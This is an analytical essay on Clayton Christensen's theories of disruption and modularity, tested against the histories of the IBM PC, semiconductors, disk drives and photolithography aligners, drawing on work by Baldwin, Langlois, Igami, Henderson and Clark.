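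The evidence for the software decision is strong, because IBM's chief executive at the time, Thomas Watson Jr., explained it in his autobiography. The evidence for the Microsoft contract is more circumstantial. Wu notes that IBM offered to buy a competing operating system outright, which a company afraid of controlling software might have avoided. IBM also bought a minority stake in Intel at the end of 1982, though it sold the shares within a few years.

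Together, these explanations account for the PC's modular design, early sales and low prices without relying on overshoot. Overshoot can at most help explain why the modular design kept its lead in the late 1990s.

### Why vertical firms lost their advantage

A product can be modular without its industry splitting up, so modularity alone does not explain the decline of the vertically integrated companies. Baldwin starts with their earlier advantage in running factories, where the slowest step limits output. If nine steps can handle 100 units a day and the tenth only 60, the factory produces 60. A company that controls all ten steps can move people and money to the slowest one, and then to whichever becomes slowest next. Baldwin argues that this ability helped vertically integrated companies grow large in steel, oil and other industries from the late nineteenth century onwards.

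As chips improved, computers could be designed and used in more ways, and being able to replace one part with a better one became more valuable. By the 1970s engineers across the industry knew how to design modular systems, and many firms specialized in single modules. A vertically integrated company's own disk-drive or memory group had to match the best of these specialists, and often could not.

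The vertical companies also lost control of the pace of change. A company that makes whole systems has a reason to delay a new computer while the old one is still selling. Chip makers, under pressure from Japanese competitors, committed to regular improvements. IBM tried to postpone using Intel's 80386 processor, but Compaq released a computer with it in 1986.

*The Vanishing Hand* (Langlois, 2002) puts less weight on chips and more on the growth of markets. Langlois argues that companies integrate when the suppliers and market institutions they need do not yet exist. As markets grow, specialists appear, contracts and standards improve, and companies have less reason to do everything themselves. He calls this the "vanishing hand", a reference to the business historian Alfred Chandler, who had described corporate management as a "visible hand" that replaced the market.

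This explanation fits the timing of the PC better than overshoot does. Lowe's team could build a computer in a year because other firms already made processors, printers and software for small machines. On Langlois's account, the industry needed only enough suppliers to split up, whether or not buyers were satisfied with the performance of their computers.

Langlois's explanation also allows integration to return. His example is the Swiss watch industry in the 1980s, when electronic watches from Japan had made many of its mechanical skills obsolete. While other industries were splitting up, Nicolas Hayek combined fragments of the Swiss industry into one vertically integrated company, because someone had to reorganize its skills quickly and as a whole. Christensen would expect integration to return when products fall short of buyers' needs, and Langlois when existing suppliers cannot provide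 what a new technology requires. The two conditions will often occur together, which makes the explanations hard to separate.

IBM's own decline in PCs may have had less to do with either theory than with conflict between its divisions. In *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson reject the view that IBM failed because it bought key components from other companies. They note that it built a PC business worth $4 billion, which on its own would have been the third-largest computer company in the world. They trace the trouble to assets that the PC and mainframe divisions had to share, above all IBM's reputation. Mainframe customers valued close support and cautious technical change, while the PC market rewarded speed. The divisions fought over how to run the PC business until IBM gave control to the mainframe side. Bresnahan and colleagues argue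 that these conflicts forced the PC division into the mistakes that lost IBM control of the standard.

The collapse of the minicomputer makers is evidence for the theory of disruption. Grove told Christensen that DEC's engineers could easily have designed a PC. But DEC needed gross margins of about 45% on machines that typically sold for $250,000, and a PC sold for about $2,000, with margins heading towards 20%. DEC would have faced the same problem even if the PC had been fully integrated.

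### Where the profit went

Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, begin with IBM's decision to buy the PC's processor and operating system from outside suppliers. At the time, they write, IBM had 70% of the mainframe market and earned 95% of that market's profits. Intel and Microsoft went on to capture most of the computer industry's profits. The 70% figure matches the Justice Department's estimate, but Christensen gave no source for the 95% when he repeated it in 2004.

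His explanation is that profit goes to whoever solves the problem customers still have. When computers were not good enough, their performance depended on how well the parts worked together, so the designer of the whole system earned the profit and its suppliers earned almost nothing. Once the design was modular, any assembler could buy the same parts. Compaq could try to beat Dell by adding a faster processor or a bigger disk, but Dell could immediately do the same. The remaining differences in performance came from inside the parts, and the profit moved there.

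Costs reinforce this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an integrated computer costs $1 billion to design and $1,000 per unit to make, while a modular one costs $10 million to design and $1,900 per unit for parts and assembly. The integrated computer has the lower total cost only if its maker produces more than 1.1 million units.

| Units sold | Cost per integrated computer | Cost per modular computer |
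|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $5,000 | $1,940 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000 | $1,910 |

The larger integrated maker has a $3,000 advantage per machine over the smaller one and can keep much of it as profit, while the larger assembler has an advantage of only $30. An advantage that small helps explain why few PC assemblers were consistently profitable. Langlois describes Dell as the one spectacular success and attributes its profits to the way it organized suppliers and deliveries.

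Christensen generalized this shift into a rule, the conservation of attractive profits. When one layer becomes modular and loses its profit, an adjacent layer becomes integrated and gains it. In 2004, an audience member asked whether the profit might disappear instead. Christensen replied that it would go to different firms, but his argument does not establish this. If competition lowers prices in one layer and no other layer raises its prices, the buyers of the finished product keep the difference.

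He also called the rule the conservation of modularity, because it concerns which side of an interface has to adapt. A programmer writing an application for Windows might want Microsoft to change 25 lines of its code so that the application runs better. Microsoft has to refuse because the change might damage something else in Windows, so the application must fit the operating system. Linux has open code and a modular design, so the programmer could adapt it to suit the application. Asymco's *Law of conservation of modularity* makes the same point about hardware. PC makers had to design their machines around Intel's processor because the processor limited performance.

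Suppose a computer performs only as well as the weaker of two parts, the processor and the rest of the machine. The processor scores 100 and the rest of the machine scores 120 if they use the connection that suits the processor best. They score 80 and 150 if they use the one that suits the rest of the machine best. The computer therefore scores 100 if the computer maker adapts to the processor, and 80 if the processor maker adapts instead.

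In a handheld device, the rest of the machine might score 70 with the connection the processor works best with and 90 with the connection it works best with itself. The device would then score 70 if its maker adapted to the processor, and 80 if the processor maker adapted to the device. Christensen made this argument about the BlackBerry, an early email phone, which he thought needed a processor tailored to it. The argument holds only when no single connection suits both parts, so one side has to compromise.

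A part can limit a computer's performance and still earn little profit if many firms make it. Every PC needed memory chips, and more or faster memory would always have helped. Yet in 1985, fierce price competition and a recession forced all but two of the American firms selling memory chips to leave the business. Intel, one of the firms that left, then ended agreements that had let other companies use its processor designs, and began releasing new processors more quickly. By 1998, its revenue exceeded that of the next three chip makers combined.

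This contrast fits Baldwin's (2022) argument that the key to earning a profit from a large technical system is controlling a "strategic bottleneck", a component that is both essential and unique. According to the abstract of a chapter by Baldwin in *Design rules, volume 2*, the owners of these components split the surplus between them. Memory was essential but not unique. IBM's BIOS was essential and unique until competitors learned to reproduce it. Intel's processors and Microsoft's operating system remained hard to replace because so much software depended on them.

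The two accounts differ on whether interfaces can be profitable. Windley, in notes on the 2004 talk, inferred that nobody would make money from SOAP, a standard for exchanging messages between programs, and that the money would go to the services that used it. Baldwin lists control of the information that makes products compatible as one way to hold a bottleneck. Microsoft's history supports Baldwin's view, since the company kept earning large profits from Windows for many years after ordinary office work had stopped needing faster PCs.

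### Finding the layer that is not good enough

When asked how to apply the rule, Christensen said to look for whatever is not yet good enough in the system that reaches the customer. A company should integrate across the interface that causes the shortfall, and the layer next to it should become modular. To turn this into a forecast, an analyst would have to take several steps before looking at anyone's profits.

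1. Choose one group of customers and one use, since a PC can be fast enough for letters and too slow for engineering.
2. Find out which improvement these customers still pay extra for, by comparing the prices of otherwise similar products.
3. Replace one part at a time with a better one and measure how much the whole system improves. If no single replacement helps much, the problem lies in how the parts fit together.
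4. Name the layer that should gain profit, the layer that should lose it, and a date.

In 1981, this procedure would probably have pointed to Intel. A faster processor visibly improved almost every program, and buyers paid more for it. The procedure is much less likely to have pointed to Microsoft, because customers were not paying extra for a better operating system. IBM offered its PC with three, and Microsoft's was the cheapest, at $40. Microsoft's operating system became valuable because so many programs came to need it, which an analyst could have foreseen by asking what would be hard to replace.

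Without such steps, the rule is almost impossible to disprove, because anyone can look at a profitable layer and conclude that it was the one that was not good enough. In the 2004 talk, Christensen said that Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, earned its money by keeping the operating system from crashing. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, whose thinking he had just praised, disagreed from the audience and said that Red Hat's real skill was assembling software from many sources. Christensen also recalled thinking that Nokia was foolish to give away its phone operating system, until a student used the same rule to argue that the decision was clever.

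Evidence against the rule would include profit vanishing from one layer without appearing in another, or remaining for years in a layer whose products already exceed buyers' needs. It would also include two neighbouring layers both earning high profits from proprietary designs, because under the rule one of them should have become modular.

### The semiconductor forecasts

In 2004 Christensen made forecasts specific enough to check. He started from the shift to custom chips that he and Bass had predicted two years earlier, which he thought would require chip factories to become much faster. An order could take three months to pass through a factory because large stocks of half-finished chips waited between the machines. Baldwin describes such stocks as a way of making a process modular, since a delay at one step does not immediately stop the next. Christensen thought factories would eliminate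 most of these stocks and process chips the way Toyota makes cars. Equipment makers would have to adapt their machines to the factory. Profit would therefore move from processors and equipment to the device and the factory.

The forecast about custom chips has largely come true. Apple designs the processors for its phones and computers, and Amazon and Google design chips for their own data centres. But the reason given for it, that designers had transistors to spare, was mostly wrong. Apple and other leading designers have instead used the newest manufacturing processes to fit tens of billions of transistors on a chip.

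He was also right that factories could be very profitable. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, has kept more than half of its revenue as gross profit in recent years. This was somewhat predictable, since TSMC was already among the 14 most valuable firms on Baldwin's list for 2000. Its main advantage is making smaller and more efficient circuits than its competitors, reliably and in large numbers, rather than the speed he described. An advanced chip still commonly takes about three months to make, and factories still carry silicon wafers between machines in batches of up to 25.

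The forecast about equipment was wrong. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its machines are proprietary, extremely complex and very profitable, and chip makers have to plan their factories around them.

Processor designers also kept their profits. Nvidia, which designs chips and has TSMC make them, has become one of the most valuable companies in the world, largely because of demand from AI. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML occupy neighbouring layers and all earn high profits at once, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that one layer gains what the next one loses. It fits Baldwin's account, since each company supplies something essential that its customers cannot easily get elsewhere.

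A defender could say that demand for computing has grown so much that none of these layers is good enough any longer, but Christensen's theory would then favour a company that both designs and makes its chips. He said in 2004 that Intel had to stay integrated at the high end, because design and manufacture had no clean interface there, and that it would be "crazy" for Intel to sell its factories. Intel kept them and fell behind TSMC in manufacturing. AMD moved its factories into a separate company in 2009 and later took market share from Intel with processors that TSMC made.

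## Disk drives: the original evidence and what later studies found in it

PC makers bought their disk drives, like their processors, from specialist firms. Christensen studied the drive makers before he wrote about computers in general, and both of his theories grew out of that work. In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, Christensen (1993) asked why leading manufacturers kept losing their position as drives became smaller, and his answer became the theory of disruption. He also argued there that integrated firms had lost out to more specialized ones, which is closer to the later claim about modularity. Later researchers have mostly tested the first argument, so there is much less evidence on the second.

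### Smaller drives for different buyers

A disk drive stores data as magnetic marks on spinning disks, which a small head on a moving arm reads and writes. In the mid-1970s, most drives had 14-inch disks and went into mainframes. Over the next decade, manufacturers introduced three smaller sizes that mattered commercially. Each new size held less data than buyers of the previous size wanted, so it sold first to makers of a different kind of computer. The capacities below, in megabytes (MB), come from *The Innovator's Dilemma*, in which Christensen reused and extended the data from his history.

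| Disk size | First main buyers | Capacity when new | What the established buyers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 inches | Mainframe makers | About 130 MB with a typical mainframe in 1974 | – |
| 8 inches | Minicomputer makers | 10–40 MB in 1978–80 | 300–400 MB (mainframes) |
| 5.25 inches | Desktop computer makers | 5–10 MB in 1980 | 40–60 MB (minicomputers) |
| 3.5 inches | Portable computer makers | 10–20 MB in 1984–85 | 40–60 MB (desktops) |

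The new 5.25-inch drives were bad value by the measures established buyers cared about. In 1981, a typical 8-inch drive held 60 MB and cost $3,000, or $50 per megabyte. A 5.25-inch drive held 10 MB and cost $2,000, or $200 per megabyte. But the smaller drive weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and fitted inside a desktop computer.

The new sizes used mostly familiar parts in a new arrangement. An 8-inch drive typically had a mains-voltage motor in one corner that turned the disks with a belt and pulleys. In the 5.25-inch drive, engineers put a flat 12-volt motor directly under the spindle. Christensen classed this as architectural innovation, a change in how parts are linked that leaves the parts largely unchanged.

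Of the 17 companies that made disk drives in 1976, all but IBM had failed or sold their drive business by 1995. Another 129 firms entered during that period, and 109 of them also failed. Any account of the industry therefore has to explain why both newcomers and established firms failed.

### Capacity supplied and capacity shipped

For each type of computer, Christensen compared the trend in disk capacity supplied with the trend in capacity demanded. He measured supply as the average capacity of all the drives of a given size introduced each year, and demand as the capacity of the hard disk that came with the median-priced computer of that type. He then fitted a line through each set of points.

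The capacity of 14-inch drives grew by about 22% a year, while the capacity shipped with mainframes grew by 15%. At those rates, supply would take about 12 years to double relative to demand. The capacity of 8-inch drives grew much faster, by more than 40% a year. At 40%, an 8-inch drive with a quarter of the capacity a mainframe needed would catch up in about seven years, since (1.40/1.15)^7 ≈ 4. Mainframe makers could therefore have good reason to reject the 8-inch drive at first, and it could still win their business later.

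The lines for the three smaller sizes rose roughly in parallel. Christensen attributed this to their makers having reasonable access to the same improvements in components. To enter a new market, a firm needed only a product of the right size, not a better head or disk than its competitors had.

The demand line shows the disk capacity that computer makers installed at the prices of the day, which may be less than their customers could have used. If drives had been cheaper, the median computer might have come with more capacity. Where the supply line for 8-inch drives crosses the demand line for mainframes, the smaller drive has become adequate for a typical mainframe as sold. That is enough for the theory of disruption, but it is weaker evidence of overshoot because it doesn't show that mainframe users had stopped paying for more capacity.

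Christensen also used drive prices to estimate what different buyers were paying for. Makers of portable computers paid extra for a smaller drive, while makers of mainframes and minicomputers did not. This evidence supports his view that buyers in these markets wanted different things, and it doesn't depend on how anyone draws the demand line.

### Established firms arrived late

Two-thirds of the firms that made 14-inch drives for the open market never introduced an 8-inch one, and the rest were about two years behind the newcomers. The economist Mitsuru Igami later digitized the *Disk/Trend Reports*, the annual industry survey that Christensen had used, and reported much the same pattern in a draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013). Among the major firms, pooled across all the changes of size from 14 inches to 2.5, only about half of the established ones ever moved to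 the next size, and those that did were again about two years late.

Christensen tested one obvious explanation, that engineers at established firms had become stuck in old ways of designing drives. He asked whether newcomers got more performance out of the same components. Some firms did better than others, but the difference between established firms and newcomers was not statistically significant.

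His own explanation was that established firms listened to their existing customers. Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes in 1985. Its marketing staff showed them to desktop computer makers, who wanted more capacity at a lower price per megabyte, and Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, founded by former employees of Seagate and another drive maker, began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1987, mostly to Compaq for portable and compact computers. Seagate followed in 1988.

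The next change of size supports this explanation. Makers of portable computers, who were already buying 3.5-inch drives, wanted the 2.5-inch drive because it was smaller. A start-up called Prairietek was first to market in 1989, but this time an established firm won: Conner had about 95% of sales by the end of 1990. Firms could evidently change the size of their drives quickly when their main customers asked for it.

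*The Innovator's Dilemma* also reports that only three of the 51 firms that entered established markets ever reached $100 million in annual revenue, compared with 37% of the firms that entered a market less than two years old. Average cumulative revenue was about $65 million for firms that entered established markets and about $1.9 billion for those that entered young ones. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it does not show that disruption caused it. The young markets included desktop computer drives, where sales grew enormously. A firm that joined such a market early could have done well even if every established drive maker had joined at the same time.

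### Did experience hold firms back?

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner studied the competition from 1971 to 1988 to pack more data onto a disk. Firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to bring out an improved drive. This only partly resembles Christensen's picture of complacent leaders, because Lerner measured the kind of progress that existing customers valued, where Christensen expected established firms to do well. Many of the followers were also established firms. The result fits economic models in which a leader has less to gain from the next improvement than its rivals have.

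In *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), Andrew King and Christopher Tucci found that the firms with the most experience in existing markets were more likely to enter the market for a new drive size. If success in an old market blinded firms to new ones, these firms should have been the least likely to enter. Firms that had already moved into a new market once were also more likely to do it again.

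These findings are compatible with Christensen's data on timing, since an experienced firm can be more likely than its peers to enter and still enter later than the start-ups. But they count against his explanation. By his reasoning, the firms with the largest sales should have found it hardest to move, because they had the most existing customers to listen to. *The innovator's dilemma?*, a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, goes further. It re-examines the years 1986 to 1988 using Christensen's data source and concludes that the data do not support his model. Three years is a short period for judging a process that usually took longer, though it includes the arrival of Conner.

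Henry Chesbrough (1999) found that established Japanese drive makers, unlike the American leaders, came through the same technological changes without losing their place to start-ups. He pointed to Japan's institutions, since engineers there rarely left to found competitors and had little venture capital if they did. According to Christensen's history, Japan had no independent start-ups in the industry. In the United States, firms descended from a single company, Shugart Associates, had earned about $9 billion between them by the end of the 1980s. Customers' demands were similar in both countries, so those demands alone can't explain why the American leaders fell. People also had to be free to leave and set up rivals, as they were in the United States.

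### Competing with one's own product

A firm that already sells 5.25-inch drives also has a reason to delay selling 3.5-inch drives, because some of the new sales will replace its old ones. Economists call this cannibalization. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, attributed at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers to cannibalization.

Suppose a new drive will earn whoever introduces it a profit of 80 before development costs. For an established firm, 40 of that comes from customers who would otherwise have bought its old drive. Developing the new drive costs the established firm 50 and a newcomer 60. The newcomer would gain 80 − 60 = 20, so it goes ahead. The established firm would lose 10 (80 − 40 − 50 = −10), so it waits, even though it could develop the drive for less.

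A second incentive, which economists call preemption, works in the opposite direction. If launching early kept out a rival that would have cost the established firm 30, the early launch would be worth 30 more, and the result would change from −10 to 20. Theory alone doesn't determine whether cannibalization or preemption is stronger, so Igami estimated both, using data on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives.

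1. Prices and quantities showed how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and therefore how many old sales a new drive would replace.
2. A model of competition among drive makers turned those estimates into production costs and profits for any number of active firms.
3. Igami then looked for the costs of innovation that would best explain when firms had actually entered, left or launched the new drive. The model assumed that firms looked ahead and anticipated what their rivals would do. It allowed different costs for established firms and newcomers.

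Igami used the estimated model to simulate an industry in which established firms ignored the effect of a new drive on their old sales. In the example above, they would leave out the 40, expect a gain of 80 − 50 = 30, and launch. Cannibalization explains the share of the gap between established firms and newcomers that disappears in this simulation, compared with one that includes every incentive. Igami's draft estimated that share at 51% or more, so the exact figure depends on details of the model, but the share is above half in both versions.

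Igami also found that established firms had substantially lower innovation costs than newcomers. The model assumes that firms decide rationally, so a firm that was too slow or inattentive to innovate would appear to have high innovation costs. Igami suggested that cannibalization may account for much of what other researchers had called inertia.

Christensen instead argued that managers turned down the small drive because their customers did not want it and the new market looked too small to matter. In his account they failed to see how quickly the drive would improve, whereas managers in Igami's account foresee the improvement and delay because delaying is profitable. Cannibalization also requires the old and new drives to compete for the same buyers, but in Christensen's account they initially sell to different buyers.

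Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* that the 3.5-inch drive took few sales from Seagate while it was going into portable computers. Seagate waited until the drive was good enough for desktops, and by then any sales it made replaced sales of its older product. Waiting had brought about the cannibalization it feared. The two mechanisms may therefore belong to different stages. Igami's estimate applies best once both sizes were competing for desktop computers, and is less useful for explaining why Seagate shelved a prototype in 1985.

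The advice depends on which explanation is right. Christensen recommended giving a disruptive product to a separate unit with its own customers. If Igami is right, such a unit would launch sooner because it would ignore the sales its parent company would lose, but the parent's owners could end up worse off.

### Was Seagate a victim?

The best-known attack on the disk drive history is a June 2014 *New Yorker* article by the Harvard historian Jill Lepore. Lepore objected that Seagate, Christensen's example of an established firm that moved too late, had thrived. According to a passage quoted in Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*, Seagate's sales doubled between 1989 and 1990 to $2.4 billion. In 1997, the year of Christensen's book, it was the largest company in the industry, with revenue of $9 billion. Most of the newcomers Christensen had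 celebrated no longer existed. Lepore concluded, in a passage quoted in *Christensen's Disruptive Innovation* (2014), that manufacturers that were good at incremental improvement seemed to have won in the longer term.

The sales figures weaken Christensen's argument less than they appear to. Seagate bought the disk drive business of Control Data, an older computer company, in 1989. Christensen reported the purchase in 1993 and put the revenue from that business at about $1 billion, which would account for most of the increase. He wrote that the smaller drives had made Seagate's revenue stagnate, and he agreed with observers who credited the purchase with saving the company. By 1993, Conner and Quantum had pushed Seagate into a weak third place in drives for personal computers. But Lepore was right about the longer run. Seagate merged with Conner in 1996, and in 2006 it bought Maxtor, which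 had earlier taken over Quantum's disk drive business, so Seagate ended up owning what remained of both rivals.

How to classify Quantum's history depends on what counts as a firm. Quantum made 8-inch drives successfully but missed the 5.25-inch generation almost completely. In 1986–87, it absorbed a partly owned subsidiary that made a 3.5-inch product, and the subsidiary's executives took over. Christensen treated this as the end of one company and the start of another. Someone else could count Quantum as an established firm that recovered by backing a small team, which would be a success for the remedy he later recommended.

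Lepore also criticized Christensen's research for counting a firm as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any one year from 1977 to 1989. A firm could collapse soon afterwards and still count as a success. Christensen's co-author Raynor replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that any threshold is arbitrary, and that Lepore had not shown that a different one would change the results. The book's comparison between new and established markets, which uses $100 million, suggests that a higher threshold would not change them. But both thresholds measure only whether a firm became large, not whether it lasted. Growth may be what matters to someone deciding whether to start a company, but a claim that newcomers displace established firms also needs evidence about survival.

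Raynor had a better answer to Lepore's point that the industry had since settled down. He argued that the theory does not require disruption to continue forever, and that stability in the 1990s and 2000s is no evidence that the upheavals of the 1980s never happened. He also argued that case studies are for building a theory, while testing its predictions requires statistics on a whole population. This is a fair defence of Christensen's method, but it means that the disk drive industry cannot count as independent confirmation of a theory built from it.

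Christensen agreed with Lepore that people overused the word "disruption", but called her article "a criminal act of dishonesty", a phrase quoted in the headline of Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. Electronic Design noted that he did not discuss disk drives in the interview. In *Lepore's missing cites*, the economist Joshua Gans complained instead that Lepore's most important objections were not new. He listed Lerner, Chesbrough, King and Tucci, and Igami among the researchers who had already re-examined the industry. Their work is a better basis for judging the theory than Seagate's fate is, because it compares many firms.

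### The 1.8-inch forecast

In 1995, Christensen and his Harvard colleague Joseph Bower used the pattern to forecast that new competitors would displace companies that stayed with 2.5-inch drives. Drives with 1.8-inch disks had appeared, and the leading firms were ignoring them in a way that Christensen and Bower found "eerily familiar". Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, publicly disagreed, and they answered that he was making exactly the mistake they had warned against. Marks was right, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* recounts in a wider survey of Christensen's examples. The 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes came to dominate the industry, and manufacturers eventually stopped making 1.8-inch drives.

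The 1.8-inch drive found a new market in music players, starting with Apple's first iPod in 2001. But the supplier was Toshiba, a large established firm, and music players later switched to flash memory. The drive never improved enough to enter the main market for laptops.

Christensen and Bower seem to have extrapolated from the sequence of sizes. Their own theory gave them a reason for caution, because the 2.5-inch drive had already shown that a smaller disk is not necessarily disruptive. A disruptive drive needs a new group of buyers to support it while it improves, and it must improve fast enough to satisfy the old buyers. In 1995, nobody had much evidence on either point. The failure is only one case, but it is stronger evidence than another example from the 1980s would be, because Christensen and Bower made their prediction before they knew the outcome.

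### Integration in a maturing industry

Christensen compared drives for different customers, not modular drives with integrated ones, so his evidence doesn't directly show whether modular designs beat integrated ones. An 8-inch drive was no more modular than a 14-inch drive. Throughout these changes, the drive was a replaceable part of the computer, connected through a standard interface, while its heads, disks and motor had to work together very precisely.

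Christensen's evidence on integration is about firms. He wrote partly in response to Chandler, who had found large integrated companies at the head of many industries. Tom Nicholas traces this influence in a 2021 review, *How History Shaped the Innovator's Dilemma*. Disk drives fitted Chandler's pattern at first. In 1976, computer makers produced about half of all drives, by value, for their own machines. By the mid-1980s, about three-quarters of production was sold to other companies for use in their computers. Christensen concluded that integration was an advantage in the industry's early years but became a disadvantage as the industry matured. Networks of "tightly focused, less integrated independent companies" had displaced most of the integrated pioneers.

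The integrated firms did lose share, but there are other ways to explain it. The market for personal computers grew rapidly, and most of the companies that assembled them had never made disk drives, so independent drive makers would have gained share even if integrated firms had remained just as good at making drives for themselves. IBM, which had developed many of the key technologies, did not sell its components to other companies during this period. Many outsiders thought it feared strengthening the government's antitrust case, although none of the IBM engineers and executives whom Christensen interviewed gave that reason. If the outsiders were right, the independents owed some of their success to the absence of their strongest potential competitor.

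Christensen also left vertically integrated firms out of his analysis of which companies led each change in drive size. He reasoned that a firm such as IBM launched a new drive when its own computers needed one. Leaving them out was sensible for a study of strategy in the drive business, but his main evidence about disruption therefore cannot show how integrated and specialist firms compared.

Integration can also mean that a drive maker produces its own heads and disks, whether or not it makes computers. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. James Porter, who edited the *Disk/Trend Reports*, told Igami that neither making components nor buying them had a clear advantage. Seagate's recovery suggests that making them helps. Seagate gained advanced head technology from Control Data and combined it with its own skill in volume manufacturing to win a strong position in drives for engineering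 workstations. Workstation customers were demanding, and Christensen's later theory would predict that integration helps most in serving such customers.

The industry also did not keep moving towards specialists. In the 1990s, the magnetoresistive head, a more sensitive reading device, made heads and disks harder to design separately. Western Digital bought the assets of the head maker Read-Rite in 2003 and the disk maker Komag in 2007. Christensen could explain these purchases as a return to integration after the interfaces stopped working well. But by then few drive makers were left, and an independent supplier could lose much of its business if one customer went elsewhere, so a drive maker might buy its supplier just to secure its supply of parts.

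The life-cycle claim requires evidence that surplus performance came first and caused specialization. In disk drives, the shift towards specialist firms is well documented and capacity can be measured reasonably well, but the effect of surplus capacity cannot be separated from that of the growing PC market. The successive changes in drive size are not independent tests, because many of the same suppliers, founders and investors took part in several of them.

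## Photolithography machines: why established firms missed redesigns of the whole

Christensen considered whether disk drive engineers had become stuck in old ways of designing, and found no significant difference between established firms and newcomers. That explanation has more support in the industry that makes machines for printing patterns on chips. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, traced that industry's history from 1962 to 1986. Four times in a row, the leading firm lost its position to a newcomer whose machine used largely familiar technology. In nearly every case, the leader had invested heavily in the new generation, with little success.

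### Five generations of machines

Chip makers build a chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist and shine light onto it through a patterned mask. They then strip away the exposed resist, and the resist that remains controls where the next step adds or removes material. They may repeat this up to 20 times, and each layer has to line up precisely with the one before.

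A photolithographic aligner positions the mask over the wafer, holds both in place and exposes the resist. Better aligners print smaller features, spoil fewer wafers or handle more wafers per hour.

| Generation | How it works | Leading firms' shares of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | The mask touches the wafer and casts a shadow on it | Cobilt 44%, Kasper 17% |
| Proximity aligner | A small gap separates the mask from the wafer | Canon 67%, Kasper 8% |
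| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors project the mask's image and scan it across the wafer | Perkin-Elmer 78%, Canon 21% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area of the wafer at a time | GCA 55%, Perkin-Elmer 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | The lens is larger, and the machine aligns each area separately | Nikon 70%, GCA 12% |

The shares are of each generation's total sales up to 1986, adjusted for inflation. Nikon's share is the least reliable, because second-generation steppers had only recently gone on sale.

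Chip makers had good reasons to want the new machines. Contact between the mask and the wafer could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer, while a gap between them avoided this but blurred the mask's shadow. According to Chip History's *Perkin Elmer*, only 10% or 20% of the older aligners' output was good, and Perkin-Elmer's scanner raised this to around 70%. So Christensen's explanation for disk drives, that firms fail by listening to their customers, doesn't fit this industry well.

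### The machine that Kasper took for a copy

Kasper Instruments, founded in 1968, supplied about half of the market for contact aligners by 1973. In five years its engineers had reduced the smallest feature their machines could print from 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to five. In 1973 Kasper became the first firm to sell a contact aligner that could also work with a gap between the mask and the wafer. Nearly half of the aligners it sold from 1974 could do this, but customers rarely used the feature.

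The problem was the mechanism that set the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, it only has to separate the two while the machine lines them up. They then touch during the exposure, which keeps them parallel, so small errors in the mechanism hardly matter. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask precisely at the right height and parallel to the wafer. Its accuracy depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper treated the new aligner as a routine addition to its product line and made only slight changes to its existing mechanism.

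When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed many of the errors on distortions from the customers' wafer processing. It believed such distortions had been the main source of errors with contact aligners, and it spent very little time improving the gap mechanism. Later, a team at Kasper examined Canon's proximity aligner and pronounced it "merely a copy" of their own. The team had judged it by the criteria for contact aligners, so they overlooked Canon's redesigned gap mechanism.

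Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981. Henderson and Clark consider its outdated understanding of the machine a critical factor. They acknowledge that the company also struggled to design an automatic alignment system and to manage a high-volume factory, and that its top management changed several times.

### Four types of innovation

Henderson and Clark classify innovations by whether they overturn the basic concepts behind a product's parts and whether they change the links between those parts.

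| | Basic concepts stay the same | Basic concepts change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one in a telephone |
| **Links change** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

A maker of ceiling fans already understands the blade, motor and controls of a portable fan. In a portable fan, though, the motor sits in the room next to the blade, and the size of each affects how much air the fan can move. Because the parts are familiar, the firm may not realize how much it has to learn. If it moved into central air conditioning instead, it would need compressors and refrigerants, and the gap in its knowledge would be obvious.

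### How work comes to follow the product

Early carmakers tried petrol, electric and steam engines, and both steering wheels and tillers. Once one arrangement became standard, engineers stopped reconsidering the whole design and worked on improving the parts. Henderson and Clark argue that a firm's knowledge of how the parts fit together then becomes three kinds of habit.

- **Communication channels.** The groups that design a fan's motor and blade report to the same supervisor and meet every week.
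- **Information filters.** The people who design the controls learn that they need to know the motor's power but can ignore what it is made of.
- **Problem-solving strategies.** Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at how the motor and the housing interact.

These habits save time because nobody has to think about them. When the links change, the groups keep meeting but may discuss the wrong things. In the 1970s, for instance, one carmaker used its traditional methods to design an engine hood in a new high-strength steel, and in tests the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, although no one knew quite why. The carmaker in Christensen's story about ceramic piston pins had run into the same kind of hidden dependency.

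Later leaders in lithography had similar problems. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how the individual parts of scanners and steppers would improve, but did not foresee how better lenses and resist would together favour the stepper. GCA called Nikon's stepper a copy. GCA had organized its engineers by component, so even after it recognized the threat, few of them were responsible for understanding how the parts interacted.

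Henderson and Clark interviewed more than 100 people and asked them to correct draft histories, but the people who explained these failures already knew which firms had won. Henderson and Clark also chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation affecting established firms. The cases are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they can't show how often it operates.

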